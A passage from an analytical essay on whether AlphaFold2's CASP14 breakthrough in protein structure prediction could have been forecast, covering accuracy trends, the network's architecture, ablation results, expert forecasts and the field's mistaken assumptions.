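The same reasoning works much less well for AlphaFold2. Contact precision had risen by about 20 percentage points in 2016 and by more than 20 in 2018, but it barely rose at CASP14 in 2020. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* gives 74.4 percent for the best group in 2018 and 75.1 percent for the best group in 2020. For the 150-residue protein, that is between 22 and 23 correct predictions out of 30 in both years.

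There was more progress than the standstill suggested. According to the review, more of the 2020 free-modelling targets had few known relatives, precision depended less on the number of sequences than before, and the groups below the top had improved markedly. But there were also signs that the approach was nearing its limits. The two leading contact predictors of 2020, tFold and DeepPotential, both used residual networks. tFold's had 600 blocks and DeepPotential's had 50, but tFold's developers found that the extra depth helped only slightly.

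Meanwhile, the accuracy of finished structures rose sharply. The review gives the average TM-score of the best first-choice model for each target, where a score above 0.5 means the model has the right fold.

| Round | Free-modelling targets | Targets with templates or remote relatives |
|---|---|---|
| CASP7 (2006) | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| CASP11 (2014) | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| CASP12 (2016) | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 0.65 | 0.83 |
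| CASP14 (2020), without AlphaFold2 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| CASP14 (2020), AlphaFold2 alone | 0.84 | 0.93 |

The score on free-modelling targets rose by 0.09 from 2014 to 2016. Adding another 0.09 gives a forecast of 0.65 for 2018, which equals the actual score with AlphaFold's models included. The exact match is partly luck, because two points are too few to establish a trend, but a simple forecast could have come close to the 2018 result.

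The same rule, adding 0.09 every two years, gives 0.74 for 2020. The rest of the field scored 0.69, below that forecast, and AlphaFold2 exceeded it by 0.10. A forecaster using this rule would have expected a score near AlphaFold2's in 2022 rather than 2020. This agrees with AlQuraishi's written projection for hard targets, and it is the best that extrapolation can do for 2020.

The case that the jump could have been foreseen does not extend to the easier targets. Their average score stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 from 2006 to 2018, throughout the rise of coevolution methods and deep-learning contact prediction, and AlphaFold2 raised it to 0.93. The review counts a model as comparable to a low- or medium-resolution experiment if it scores above 0.914. In the previous three rounds, an average of 20 percent of the easier targets and none of the free-modelling targets had a model that good. AlphaFold2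 alone reached that level on 77 percent of the easier targets and about 35 percent of the free-modelling targets.

Contact precision was unlikely to predict this kind of accuracy. The top L/5 predictions cover only a small part of a protein's contacts, at most 15 percent for any target in 2016. Schaarschmidt and colleagues also tested how much the contacts helped by using Rosetta to build more than 2.6 million models of 14 CASP12 targets, with and without the contacts that different groups had predicted. Contacts often improved the models, and for one target the best model's GDT_TS rose from 35 to 52. For another, some lists in which every contact was correct produced no improvement. The researchers concluded that it "remains thus to be seen" how much structures would improve with better contacts.

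A specialist could therefore have known by early 2018 that contacts were enough to get many folds right, but not whether they would ever be enough for atomic accuracy. DeepMind did not find out either, because AlphaFold2 used a single network, trained end to end, instead of predicting distances and then folding in separate steps.

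## The case that the jump could not have been foreseen

Extrapolating from earlier GDT_TS scores underestimates AlphaFold2's result, just as extrapolating from TM-scores does. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* gives the median GDT_TS scores on free-modelling targets as about 40 for the best result in 2016, 58.9 for AlphaFold in 2018 and 87 for AlphaFold2 in 2020. Another gain as large as 2018's would have given about 78 in 2020, and shrinking the remaining distance to 100 by the same proportion as in 2018, about a third, would have given 72.

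Forecasts that miss by 9 or 15 points are not hopeless, so the case that the jump was unforeseeable depends more on the source of the gain. The gain came from a new design, which DeepMind first described publicly at the CASP14 conference, months after submitting its predictions. A larger archive of structures can't explain it. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that they trained the network on experimental structures released by 30 April 2018, the day before CASP13 posted its first targets. Tracking the growth of the Protein Data Bank would therefore not have helped a forecaster anticipate the 2020 result.

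### Keeping the whole alignment

AlphaFold2 starts with the same kinds of input as rival programs: the target's sequence, an alignment of related sequences and a few template structures if any exist. Earlier programs reduced the alignment to statistics for each pair of positions and then discarded the sequences. AlphaFold2 keeps the sequences, or a sample of them if the alignment has very many, in a grid with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. Each cell holds a list of numbers, which at first describes little more than the amino acid there.

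The network updates these cells with attention, a technique from machine translation. Every cell produces three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update cell i, the network multiplies its query by the key of each cell j and turns the results into weights. Leaving out some refinements,

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m)

where the sum runs over all the cells m that cell i can draw on. The update is the average of those cells' values, using these weights. If three cells have products of 2, 0 and 0, the first supplies 79 percent of the update and the others about 11 percent each. Training adjusts how cells produce their queries, keys and values, so the network learns from data which cells matter to one another.

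AlphaFold2 uses row attention to connect the positions within one sequence, and column attention to connect different sequences at one position. Row attention passes information directly between residues, however far apart they are in the chain. The convolutional networks of 2018 passed information mainly between neighbouring squares of a map, a drawback for proteins because residues far apart in the chain often touch.

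### Pairs and triangles

A second grid, the pair representation, holds a list of numbers for every pair of residues. It resembles a map of predicted distances, but the network can store anything there that helps it predict the structure. The two grids exchange information in each of 48 successive blocks, which together form what DeepMind calls the Evoformer.

To update the pair i–j, AlphaFold2 takes columns i and j of the alignment, multiplies their numbers within each sequence and averages the products over the sequences. If the cells recorded only which amino acid was present, this average would be the table of pair frequencies, f_ij(a,b), that coevolution programs start from. AlphaFold2 can therefore reproduce these frequencies, but it learns which features to multiply and repeats the calculation in every block. The pair representation in turn adjusts the weights in row attention, so that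 residues that seem close in space can influence each other more.

The pairs also have to fit together in three dimensions. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. The 2018 programs could predict distances that contradicted one another, and the folding step then had to find a compromise. AlphaFold2 updates each pair with the help of triangles. In simplified form,

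z_ij ← z_ij + Σ a_ik × b_jk

where z_ij is the entry for residues i and j, a_ik and b_jk come from the entries for i–k and j–k, and the sum runs over the other residues k. In a 150-residue protein, each pair has 148 possible third residues. A second operation, triangle attention, does a similar job.

Neither operation forces the distances to obey the triangle rule. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the paper before publication, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that many researchers, including his own group, had been trying to impose such rules mathematically. DeepMind just made it easy for information to pass between the three sides of a triangle and left the network to learn the rest.

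### From pairs to coordinates

The structure module turns all this into a model. It treats each residue as a rigid body with its own position and orientation, and starts with all of them at the same point, facing the same way. It then moves and turns them in eight rounds, using invariant point attention. This takes the residues' current positions into account and gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. Neighbouring residues can separate, so every part of the chain can adjust at once. Small networks set the angles of the side chains. A final adjustment with a conventional force field repairs bad bonds and clashes but doesn't make the model more accurate.

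To measure errors during training, DeepMind aligns the predicted structure with the true one at a single residue and checks how far every atom is from its correct place. Repeating this for every residue penalizes wrong orientations as well as wrong positions. It also penalizes mirror images, which have the same internal distances as the true structure and so cannot be distinguished from it using a distance map.

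AlphaFold2 then feeds its result back into the network and runs again, up to three times, which DeepMind calls recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks make 192 intermediate stages, and Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted structure at each one. For LmrP, a transport protein with a deep alignment, the network reached the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the Covid-19 virus with a very shallow alignment, it rearranged the helices and strands through nearly the full depth of the network.

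### Training and confidence estimates

End-to-end training treats all these steps as one function. It traces an error in an atom's position back through the structure module and the pair representation to the layers that process the alignment, and adjusts every part together. Only the search for related sequences and templates is left out of the training. DeepMind had trained the 2018 AlphaFold to predict distances, without accounting for how much a wrong distance would distort the final structure.

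The team also hid some of the letters in the alignment and trained the network to fill them in, which teaches it how positions vary together. In a second exercise, called self-distillation, a first version of AlphaFold2 predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences with no known structure. The team then trained a new version from scratch on a mix of these predictions and experimental structures.

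To save memory, the team trained the network on pieces of at most 256 residues. Because of this, when they modelled a 2,180-residue viral enzyme whole during CASP14, its last domain came out almost completely unfolded. More training on 384-residue pieces solved the problem and, according to Jumper and colleagues, raised that domain's GDT_TS from 53 to 82.

AlphaFold2 also estimates its own accuracy. For each residue it predicts a score called lDDT, which measures how well the distances to nearby atoms match the experimental structure. On 10,795 chains released after the training cut-off, the predicted and true scores for whole chains had a correlation of 0.76. At CASP14 the team made five models of each target and usually submitted the one with the highest estimate as its first choice. The five models had a mean GDT_TS of 87.3, the first choices 88.0 and the best of each five 88.8, so the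 estimates captured a little under half of the possible gain. (Jumper and colleagues give 86 percent, but they divide the gain by the shortfall that remained.)

### What removing each part costs

DeepMind trained versions of AlphaFold2 with parts removed and published a chart of the results, which AlQuraishi discusses in his post. In *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, Hayes and Krishnan (2025) instead switched off parts of an already trained network and measured how much the TM-score fell on 154 proteins. They used OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold2, with DeepMind's trained parameters.

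| Part removed | Retrained without it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant point attention | Yes | Accuracy nearly unchanged |
| Recycling | Yes | Nearly unchanged, according to AlQuraishi |
| Both of these | Yes | Considerable drop, especially with shallow alignments |
| Hidden-letter exercise | Yes | Substantial drop with shallow alignments |
| One of the two triangle operations | Yes | Still highly accurate, but less so than with both |
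| Triangle attention | No | Little change for most proteins |
| All Evoformer attention except column attention | No | Median loss of 0.089 in TM-score |
| Transition layers, for pairs or for the alignment | No | Median loss of 0.77 or 0.83 in TM-score |
| One of two large sequence databases | No | Mean loss of 0.4 or 0.7 in GDT_TS |
| Both databases | No | Mean loss of 6.1 in GDT_TS |

The entry for recycling is in dispute. A reader who commented on AlQuraishi's post thought the same chart showed a large drop without it.

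Switching off part of a trained network shows how much that network relies on the part, but not whether a network trained without it would fail, because the later layers receive input unlike any they were trained on. Skipping AlphaFold2's transition layers ruins its predictions, but most attention-based networks have such layers, so they can't be the source of its advantage. The retrained versions are a better guide to which ideas DeepMind needed.

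The databases don't explain the advantage either. A loss of 6.1 points would still have left AlphaFold2 with an average of about 82. DeepMind had also released one of the two databases publicly, and several other CASP teams used it.

A 2023 review, *Starting at Go*, concludes from DeepMind's tests that many mechanisms contribute to AlphaFold's accuracy and that their separate effects largely add up to the total. On AlQuraishi's reading, this is wrong for at least two of them, invariant point attention and recycling. Removing either one lowers accuracy only a little, but removing both lowers it a lot, so each can apparently compensate for much of the loss of the other.

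AlQuraishi thought the design contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers, and an observer who followed only one of those ideas would have had little reason to expect the combined result. But the overlap between the parts also makes the jump easier to foresee in one way. If the network still works well without several of them, slightly different designs would probably have worked too, and DeepMind may not have needed an especially lucky combination. AlQuraishi also concluded that the problem had turned out to be easier in some ways than people had thought.

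### RGN and NEMO

By 2018, two programs already used a single trainable network to predict a protein's coordinates from its sequence. AlQuraishi had developed the recurrent geometric network (RGN), and John Ingraham and colleagues had developed NEMO at about the same time. Neither could compete with programs that made full use of alignments.

RGN read the sequence along the chain and built the structure piece by piece from predicted angles, so its parts were always consistent with one another. It built the structure once, in milliseconds, and could not correct it, so a small error in an angle near the start of the chain could move everything after it out of place. NEMO, by contrast, refined its model in about 200 steps of simulated motion. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi suggests that NEMO may have followed the physics too closely. He also thinks both teams may have made a strategic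 mistake by using single sequences or only limited evolutionary information.

In 2018, someone familiar with machine learning could reasonably have guessed that its newer methods would eventually reach proteins. End-to-end training had already succeeded in other fields. The Transformer, a network built mainly from attention, had appeared in 2017, and the first serious networks designed to handle rotation in three dimensions appeared in 2018.

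The leading groups at CASP13, however, predicted contacts or distances first and then folded the protein, and this approach was improving quickly. RGN and NEMO might have done poorly because predicting coordinates directly was a bad idea, or because they used too little of the alignment. Their scores alone were not enough to tell which. AlphaFold2 later supported the second explanation, but an observer in 2018 would have had to favor it despite the rankings.

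AlQuraishi was about as well placed as anyone outside DeepMind to make that bet. He had built RGN, and he spent the two years before CASP14 working on refinement with networks that handle rotation. Even so, he recalled that he had not expected AlphaFold2's level of accuracy until around 2030. He evidently knew a promising direction but could not predict how soon it would succeed.

Even after the CASP14 conference, AlQuraishi misjudged part of the design. DeepMind had said that AlphaFold2 used a network that handles rotation, and he guessed that it resembled a mathematically elaborate type published that year. It was closer to an older, simpler approach that Ingraham had also worked on. AlQuraishi was then shocked that removing the network made so little difference. Someone who had correctly predicted that AlphaFold2 would contain such a network would therefore have identified a part it hardly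 needed.

### The other CASP14 groups as a control

The other groups at CASP14 give a rough idea of what the field would have achieved without AlphaFold2. The usual comparison is by TM-score,

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (d_i/d_0)²)

where L is the number of residues, d_i is the distance of residue i from its true position, and d_0 is a scale that grows with the length of the protein. The program lays one structure over the other in the way that gives the highest score. For 150 residues, d_0 is about 4.6 Å, so a residue that far out of place counts half. The last column of the table gives the error that would produce each score in a protein of this length if every residue were equally far out of place.

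| CASP14 targets | Group | Average TM-score | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 targets | AlphaFold2 | 0.91 | 1.4 Å |
| 87 targets | Baker's group | 0.74 | 2.7 Å |
| Free modelling only | AlphaFold2 | 0.84 | 2.0 Å |
| Free modelling only | Baker's group | 0.61 | 3.6 Å |

Jumper and colleagues report a similar gap in backbone error. Excluding the worst-placed 5 percent of residues, AlphaFold2's median RMSD was 0.96 Å and the next best group's was 2.8 Å. The leading academic groups had usually scored almost the same as one another. At CASP14, on a few targets, the runner-up's model scored about 20 on GDT_TS, no better than a random model, while AlphaFold2's scored almost 90.

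The runner-up averaged 0.61 on free-modelling targets, close to the 0.58 that AlphaFold had scored in 2018 on a different and probably easier set. In two years, the best academic group had roughly caught up with DeepMind's previous system. AlQuraishi wrote that his expectation of a median error of 4 Å by 2022 looked about right for the next best group. He had apparently judged the pace of the rest of the field quite well but underestimated DeepMind's.

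But the other groups are an imperfect control, because they had learned from AlphaFold. At CASP13, DeepMind gave two talks with enough detail for many groups to reproduce its results right away. Baker's group later developed trRosetta, a program very similar to the first AlphaFold, and *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* attributes much of that group's progress between the two rounds to DeepMind's example. Without that help, the runner-up would probably have scored lower in 2020, so the comparison likely understates how far AlphaFold2 was ahead of an independent academic trend. DeepMind's success may also have drawn groups away from bolder ideas of their own, which would make the comparison overstate the lead, and nobody can measure either influence.

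The control also leaves out what people knew about DeepMind. The company had already beaten the recent trend once, and a forecaster could have expected it to do so again. AlQuraishi assumed it would when he made his early guess of a median around 80. That guess was closer than a forecast from the academic trend, but still 12 points too low.

### Estimating the time to an unknown solution

AlQuraishi explains his own wrong forecast by distinguishing engineering problems from scientific ones. In an engineering problem, experts know what has to be done, even if the work is long and expensive, so the open question is usually whether they have the resources. In a scientific problem, nobody yet knows how to get from start to finish. Until someone works that out, he writes in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the problem "may take a year, a decade, or a century". He had thought he understood protein structure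 prediction well, but before AlphaFold2 nobody knew for certain that a solution was possible.

If this is right, it counts against confidence in a long wait as much as in a short one. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 had taken "a year, a decade, or a century" literally and spread the probability of a solution evenly on a logarithmic scale from one year to a hundred, so that one to ten years was as likely as ten to a hundred. The median would be ten years, about what AlQuraishi recalls expecting for scores above 90 on most targets. But the chance of success would be 15 percent within two years and 30 percent within four, and the chance of a wait between 7 and 13 years would be only 13 percent. If the forecaster also allowed a 20 percent chance that no solution existed, the chance of success within two years would still be 12 percent.

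A central estimate of ten years was therefore excusable under this argument, but high confidence in it was not. AlQuraishi never gave a range, so his confidence is unknown, but his astonishment in 2020 suggests that he had thought the chance of success within two years was far below 15 percent.

A forecaster in 2018 also had a recent reason to distrust ten-year estimates. Before DeepMind's program AlphaGo appeared in 2016, the expert consensus was that a computer able to beat a top professional at the board game Go was at least a decade away, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The comparison is imperfect, because AlphaGo could generate as many practice games as it needed, while AlphaFold had only the experimental structures that laboratories had already solved. But DeepMind built both programs, and in both cases experts expected progress to be slower than it was.

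AlQuraishi's argument applies mainly to the step from the right fold to atomic accuracy, since contact prediction had already shown a way to predict the fold. Nobody had a good basis for predicting when that step would come. The organizers' remark in 2019 that models were still "a long way" from the accuracy of X-ray structures holds up better than a forecast with a date, because it was about the size of the remaining errors, not the time needed to remove them.

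## Which assumptions in the field proved wrong

Specialists expected a long wait for accurate structure prediction, for reasons that outsiders mostly didn't share. Lupas and colleagues called AlphaFold's performance in 2018 more incremental than transformational, and thought it had left nobody prepared for the 2020 results. But the surprise also came partly from researchers' older beliefs about physics, data and each other's models.

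### Atomic accuracy would need physics

CASP opened a refinement category in 2008. The organizers hand out a roughly correct model, usually from an automatic server, and groups try to move it closer to the experimental structure. In their overview of the 2016 round, Moult and colleagues wrote that one motive for the category was a belief that methods based on sequence and structure data were reaching their limits, and that models would rival experiment only after a return to physics. On this view, data could supply the fold, but removing the last few ångströms of error would require simulating the forces between atoms.

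Specialists called this last stage the endgame. Nugent, Cozzetto and Jones (2014) assessed the 2012 entries in *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* and thought the endgame would be "at least several orders of magnitude harder" than template-based modelling. They saw the most promise in new supercomputers built for molecular dynamics, which simulates the movement of atoms step by step, and were disappointed that nobody had tried them at CASP10. David Jones later worked with DeepMind on the first AlphaFold, so people close to machine learning held this view too.

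The results suggested that refining models was as hard as experts had said. In 2012, groups tried to refine 27 models, and fewer than 22 percent of their submissions had a better GDT_HA than the starting model. The largest gain was about 10 points. Only five groups did better overall than they would have by returning the starting models unchanged. In 2018, 7 of 32 groups did, according to *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP13* (Read, Sammito and colleagues, 2019). Those seven tended to judge alternative shapes with physics-based force fields and adjust their models with molecular dynamics. Physics-based methods worked poorly, but no other approach to refinement worked better. After the 2016 round, the organizers had called the belief behind the refinement category "partly true" because three of the four best methods used molecular dynamics, although only one relied on it alone.

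This evidence compared refinement methods only with one another, so it could not rule out a data-driven method that produced an accurate model without needing refinement. AlphaFold2 was such a method. It uses a force field only to tidy its finished model, which doesn't improve the accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded in their overview of CASP14 that the assumption behind the refinement category was apparently incorrect. In that round, only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average, and no refined model came near the accuracy that AlphaFold2 had reached directly.

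The organizers attributed the poor state of refinement partly to the servers, which had already refined their models before submitting them and so left less to gain. They considered the search a more basic problem, because energy barriers trapped the simulations near the starting model. The scoring formulas could apparently identify the correct structure if a program reached it, which would mean that the limit was computing speed rather than the physics. Jumper and colleagues, however, listed inaccurate models of protein physics among the obstacles, along with the amount of computation that simulation requires.

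Some refinement groups were also aiming for the wrong structure. Daniel Rigden, who assessed the category in 2020, examined seven targets on which the best models differed from experiment only in small regions. Of the 105 residues in those regions, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them into a different shape. A program that simulates one protein in water cannot reproduce that effect.

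It is hard to say how much physics AlphaFold2 has learned, and its success doesn't show that physics is irrelevant. CASP14 included two free-modelling targets that bind zinc and another that binds two hemes (iron-containing molecules). AlphaFold2 placed the surrounding parts of these proteins accurately, even though its calculation included neither zinc nor heme. A simulation that left out the metal would probably not have held those residues in position. The organizers took this as a sign that the network had not learned a force field in the usual sense, although it generalizes about as widely as one. The assumption about physics failed for single proteins, which most people had in mind when they made it, but physics may still matter for other molecules. In their overview of the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede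 and colleagues (2025) saw promise in combining physics with deep learning for antibody complexes and RNA.

### Accuracy depends on deep alignments

The assumption that accurate prediction requires a deep alignment fit the data in 2016. Predictors got their contacts from coevolution, which takes many sequences to detect, and accurate models of free-modelling targets came mostly from deep alignments. Kryshtafovych and colleagues later plotted the best GDT_TS for each such target against the depth of its alignment, relative to the protein's length. In CASP12, accuracy fell sharply for shallow alignments. In CASP13 the scores were higher but the slope was similar, and in CASP14 there was no slope.

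AlQuraishi had based much of his research on the difficulty of working with shallow alignments. That difficulty first led him to predict structures from single sequences, and he expected the solution to be doing without alignments. DeepMind kept the alignment and extracted more information from it. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written before the method was public, AlQuraishi guessed at several reasons for this improvement. The network could learn to ignore unrelated sequences included in the alignment by mistake. It could use patterns involving three or more positions, whereas the older statistics covered only pairs. A single domain also often has many more known relatives than the whole chain, so the network could work out each domain from a deep alignment and then arrange the domains with a shallower one.

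But the flat line for CASP14 is based on a small number of targets, with only 23 in the strict free-modelling class. On a much larger set of recent structures, Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy still drops when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Above about 100, more sequences bring only small gains. Results below 30 vary widely. Some models are highly accurate with only a single sequence, and the organizers noted that very few are really bad. DeepMind's team evidently thought alignment depth mattered, since they searched extra databases for relatives of ORF8.

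When the CASP organizers called the fold problem essentially solved in 2019, they said a prediction needed roughly a few dozen related sequences. Two years later that requirement had hardly changed, but meeting it now usually gave atomic detail as well as the right fold. Specialists had correctly expected alignments to matter but had underestimated how much accuracy a shallow one allowed.

Later work also suggests that the assumption was more exaggerated than false. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2*, published in 2024, still treats alignment quality as a key factor in whether AlphaFold2 produces an accurate model. At CASP16, in 2024, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that alignment depth made only a minor difference for single proteins, though few targets had shallow alignments. Yet the highest-scoring group on those proteins had put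 much of its effort into building better alignments. For RNA, *Limits of deep-learning-based RNA prediction methods* reports that accuracy rose with alignment depth for every tested method that used alignments.

### There were too few known structures

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi doubted that the 2018 trend would last, partly because new structures were becoming available slowly. There is less evidence that others thought about training data this way, although supporters of structural genomics had long argued that good predictions would require many more structures.

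AlQuraishi was right about the supply of data, but he underestimated how much a better network could still learn from the existing archive. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on structures released before CASP13 began. AlQuraishi was only partly wrong, because he had added that the trend might continue with new conceptual breakthroughs.

According to Jumper and colleagues, their design reached high accuracy using only the public archive, which held about 100,000 different proteins. They then improved it considerably with self-distillation, in which a new network learns partly from a first network's most confident predictions. These predictions contain nothing the first network did not already produce, but they help because the new network is given only a piece of each protein and a thinned-out alignment, and must predict the same structure from less evidence. Sequences were the only kind of data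 growing fast, and self-distillation turned some of them into training examples.

Zhang and Skolnick claimed in 2005 that the archive of known structures was already complete enough to solve the prediction problem, a claim that looks much better after AlphaFold2 than it did in the slow decade. AlQuraishi made a similar point in 2020, writing that experimenters had probably already found nearly every possible short protein fragment, at least in rough outline. Public money paid for most of that archive, an investment that Lupas and colleagues put at many billions of dollars, and AlQuraishi gives structural genomics part of the credit. The American structural genomics programme, which ended in 2015 short of its goal, may therefore have done more for prediction than was apparent at the time.

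It was wrong to think that a shortage of known structures was still holding back protein structure prediction in 2018. Such a shortage can still hold back other fields, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think it is the most likely reason deep learning does so much worse on RNA than on proteins.

### Agreement between methods signals accuracy

A biologist with fifty models of one protein needs to know which to trust. Since 2006, CASP has tested programs that estimate how accurate each model is. Some programs examine each model by itself. Others use consensus, choosing the model that most resembles the rest. Consensus works well when most groups are roughly right and make different mistakes.

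Specialists knew that consensus could fail. On one target in 2016, the server models scored from 13 to 73 on GDT_TS, and 97 percent scored below 50. The consensus programs did badly, while two programs that evaluated each model on its own picked the best one. Moult and colleagues reported that such programs were by then generally outperforming consensus programs, and that on average they chose a model within 5 points of the best.

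A harder test came in March 2020, when the organizers asked CASP's participants to model ten proteins of the Covid-19 virus that had, at least in part, no reliable relative of known structure. *Modeling SARS-CoV-2 proteins in the CASP-commons experiment* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) reports that 47 groups submitted more than 3,000 models and 700 sets of accuracy estimates. For the first time, CASP had to recommend models without knowing the actual structures. The accuracy estimators never all agreed on the best model for a target, and for most targets they named more than ten different models as the best.

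Judging by past rounds, agreement among estimators was an excellent guide to model quality. Česlovas Venclovas's group in Vilnius wrote a program that pools the models the estimators rank highest, then selects those that most resemble the rest of the pool. They tested it on almost 11,000 server models from CASP13. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models it selected averaged 0.622, compared with 0.640 for the best available models and 0.574 for those chosen by a simple consensus.

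Experimenters have since solved two of the ten structures, ORF3a and ORF8. Groups had submitted 153 models of the whole ORF3a protein, and only six scored above 40. Five of these came from AlphaFold, with scores from 45 to 59. The sixth, at 42, was an AlphaFold model that another group had tried to refine and made worse. Only one estimator, from Baker's group, picked any of the six, and it picked the refined model. The jury chose much less accurate models.

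A consensus can miss a good model when most models are wrong in similar ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of 153 models are right and have a similarity of 0.8 to one another. The 148 wrong models share some errors, so their similarity is 0.35 to one another and 0.25 to the right ones. A right model's average similarity to all the others is then (4 × 0.8 + 148 × 0.25) / 152 = 0.26, while a wrong model's is (147 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.25) / 152 = 0.35, so the consensus would pick a wrong model. The organizers likewise suspected that AlphaFold's models were too much better than the rest for any consensus to find them.

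The organizers wrote in their CASP14 overview that only one estimator in the exercise had chosen an AlphaFold model, and for only one target. This summary makes the estimators sound slightly worse than they were. AlphaFold's team submitted no model of ORF8 to the exercise, and no other team's model scored above 26, so there was no good model of that protein to find. The organizers later added AlphaFold's models to the sets and discussed four estimators in detail. Three of the four then chose an AlphaFold model for one domain of ORF3a, and two did for the other. For ORF8, the organizers credit one estimator with recognizing AlphaFold2's models in the text of the paper, but credit two in a figure caption. Even the estimator named in the text didn't show how far ahead the best model was. It ranked that model first with 67 out of 100, but gave more than 50 to some models whose GDT_TS was below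 20.

A program's own confidence estimates have proved a better guide to the quality of its models than estimates from other programs. At CASP16, methods for estimating model quality had to choose among about 8,000 models for each target. The models chosen using AlphaFold2's own estimates scored a median of about 0.02 lDDT below the best available model, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods.

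The field's usual tools ranked other models of ORF3a above AlphaFold's. This failure mattered because the organizers published all the models in spring 2020, before the CASP14 results. Anyone who had recognized AlphaFold's lead on ORF3a would have had an early but limited warning of those results, since a score of 59 means the right fold and little more.

Groups can also agree because they have copied the same model. For T1100, the membrane receptor that Lupas's group used to test AlphaFold2, 12 of the 20 top-ranked groups submitted essentially the same model. It came from tFold, a public server run by Tencent, and a few groups had made minor changes to it.

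### Many small groups, meeting every two years

Nearly a hundred groups, most of them academic, took part in each round of CASP. They kept their work secret between rounds more out of habit than from a belief that anyone defended. AlQuraishi had criticized this secrecy in 2018, contrasting it with machine learning, where researchers share results every few months. A faster test, CAMEO, evaluates prediction servers every week on structures that the Protein Data Bank is about to release, but he thought its targets were often too easy.

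Most people did not expect that one team could outperform all these groups combined. People began offering explanations for how DeepMind did it as soon as the results were out.

AlQuraishi gave the most credit to the researchers themselves, writing that a different group, even inside DeepMind, would probably have had a different outcome. The CASP organizers spoke of "unparalleled expertise in deep learning". AlQuraishi also thought much of AlphaFold's success in 2018 came from engineering, in particular the team's ability to train large systems. Academic laboratories had almost no well-paid software engineers.

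The evidence is mixed on whether computing power explains AlphaFold2's success, although outsiders reach for that explanation most readily. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 for several weeks on about 128 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. AlQuaraishi called this a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for such a problem. He was more puzzled that predicting each protein's structure took 5 to 40 graphics processors running for hours or days. The organizers were unsure whether a normal academic group could have afforded the computing. Tencent's laboratory presumably had plenty of computers too, but its model of T1100 was far less accurate than AlphaFold2's.

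AlQuraishi considered organization the most important factor after the individuals involved. DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties and stayed in the same job for years, while students and postdocs leave a university laboratory after a few years and need results with their own names on them. The AlphaFold2 team's conference abstract listed 18 joint first authors, which he thought academic incentives would never allow. He also saw drawbacks, because he thought a fast, focused team is better at answering questions than at finding new ones. If the same work had taken ten years instead of four, he thought, several laboratories would have published ideas that other fields could use.

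Lupas and colleagues offered a different explanation, that end-to-end training had removed human bias from the method. End-to-end training cannot be a sufficient explanation, because RGN and NEMO were also trained that way and could not compete.

In response to the argument that DeepMind succeeded because of its resources, the CASP organizers said that its team was larger than a typical academic group, but that the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power. Those resources were divided among many competing groups, which the organizers blamed partly on the way the United States funds research. This is a good argument against explaining the result by money alone, but the totals can mislead, because a hundred small clusters at a hundred universities can't easily train one large network.

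Coordination explains DeepMind's 2018 result better than its 2020 result. If AlQuraishi was right about Xu's distances and Zhang's folding program, academics already had most of what they needed in 2018, but in separate laboratories. By 2020, as the organizers acknowledged, DeepMind was using new insights of its own. The academic groups would not have produced those insights by pooling what they knew, so talent and expertise probably mattered more. CASP also deserves some credit. Hassabis had said that DeepMind likes well-defined problems with clear measures of success, and the academic groups had spent 26 years turning protein structure prediction into such a problem.

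Experts were therefore surprised because they had misjudged both the science and who would do the work. AlQuraishi's early guess about CASP14 helps to separate the two mistakes. By 2020 he had corrected the second, since he knew how fast DeepMind could move and had explained why academic groups were slow, but his guess was still 12 points too low. The remaining error came from misjudging the science, and the belief about physics probably contributed most to it. That belief made atomic accuracy look like a separate project that could hardly start until the folds were right.

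## How fast academic groups were expected to catch up, and how fast they did

After CASP14, academic groups knew that a neural network could reach atomic accuracy but had only an outline of how DeepMind had built one. Guesses at DeepMind's lead over them ranged from two to ten years. Within seven months, David Baker's group had released RoseTTAFold, a program nearly as accurate as DeepMind's.

People have used "replication" for several different achievements. A group can match DeepMind's accuracy by any method, rebuild DeepMind's method from a talk or an outline without the code, train a new copy of the network from a full public description, or run the software that DeepMind released. Running the software requires none of the skills needed for the other three. The review *Exploring the World of Membrane Proteins* confuses two of these achievements when it describes RoseTTAFold as a modification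 of AlphaFold2's code, which was not public when RoseTTAFold came out.

### trRosetta and the first AlphaFold

In December 2018, AlQuraishi reported in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that DeepMind had no plans to release AlphaFold's source code and was unlikely to open a public server soon. He still expected academic groups to improve substantially "in fairly short order", because he thought about half of AlphaFold's gain came from simple ideas that anyone could adopt.

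He was right. Jianyi Yang's lab had developed trRosetta with Baker's group. According to the lab's *trRosetta News*, a public server for the method opened on 1 August 2019, eight months after the CASP13 results. Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues described the method in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations* on 2 January 2020 and released all the code. Senior and colleagues' paper on AlphaFold appeared in print four weeks later.

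trRosetta builds structures from predicted distances much as AlphaFold does, but it also predicts five angles for each pair of residues. Two residues 8 Å apart can face each other or face away, and a distance can't tell these arrangements apart. Together, the distance and the five angles fix the position of one residue's backbone relative to the other's.

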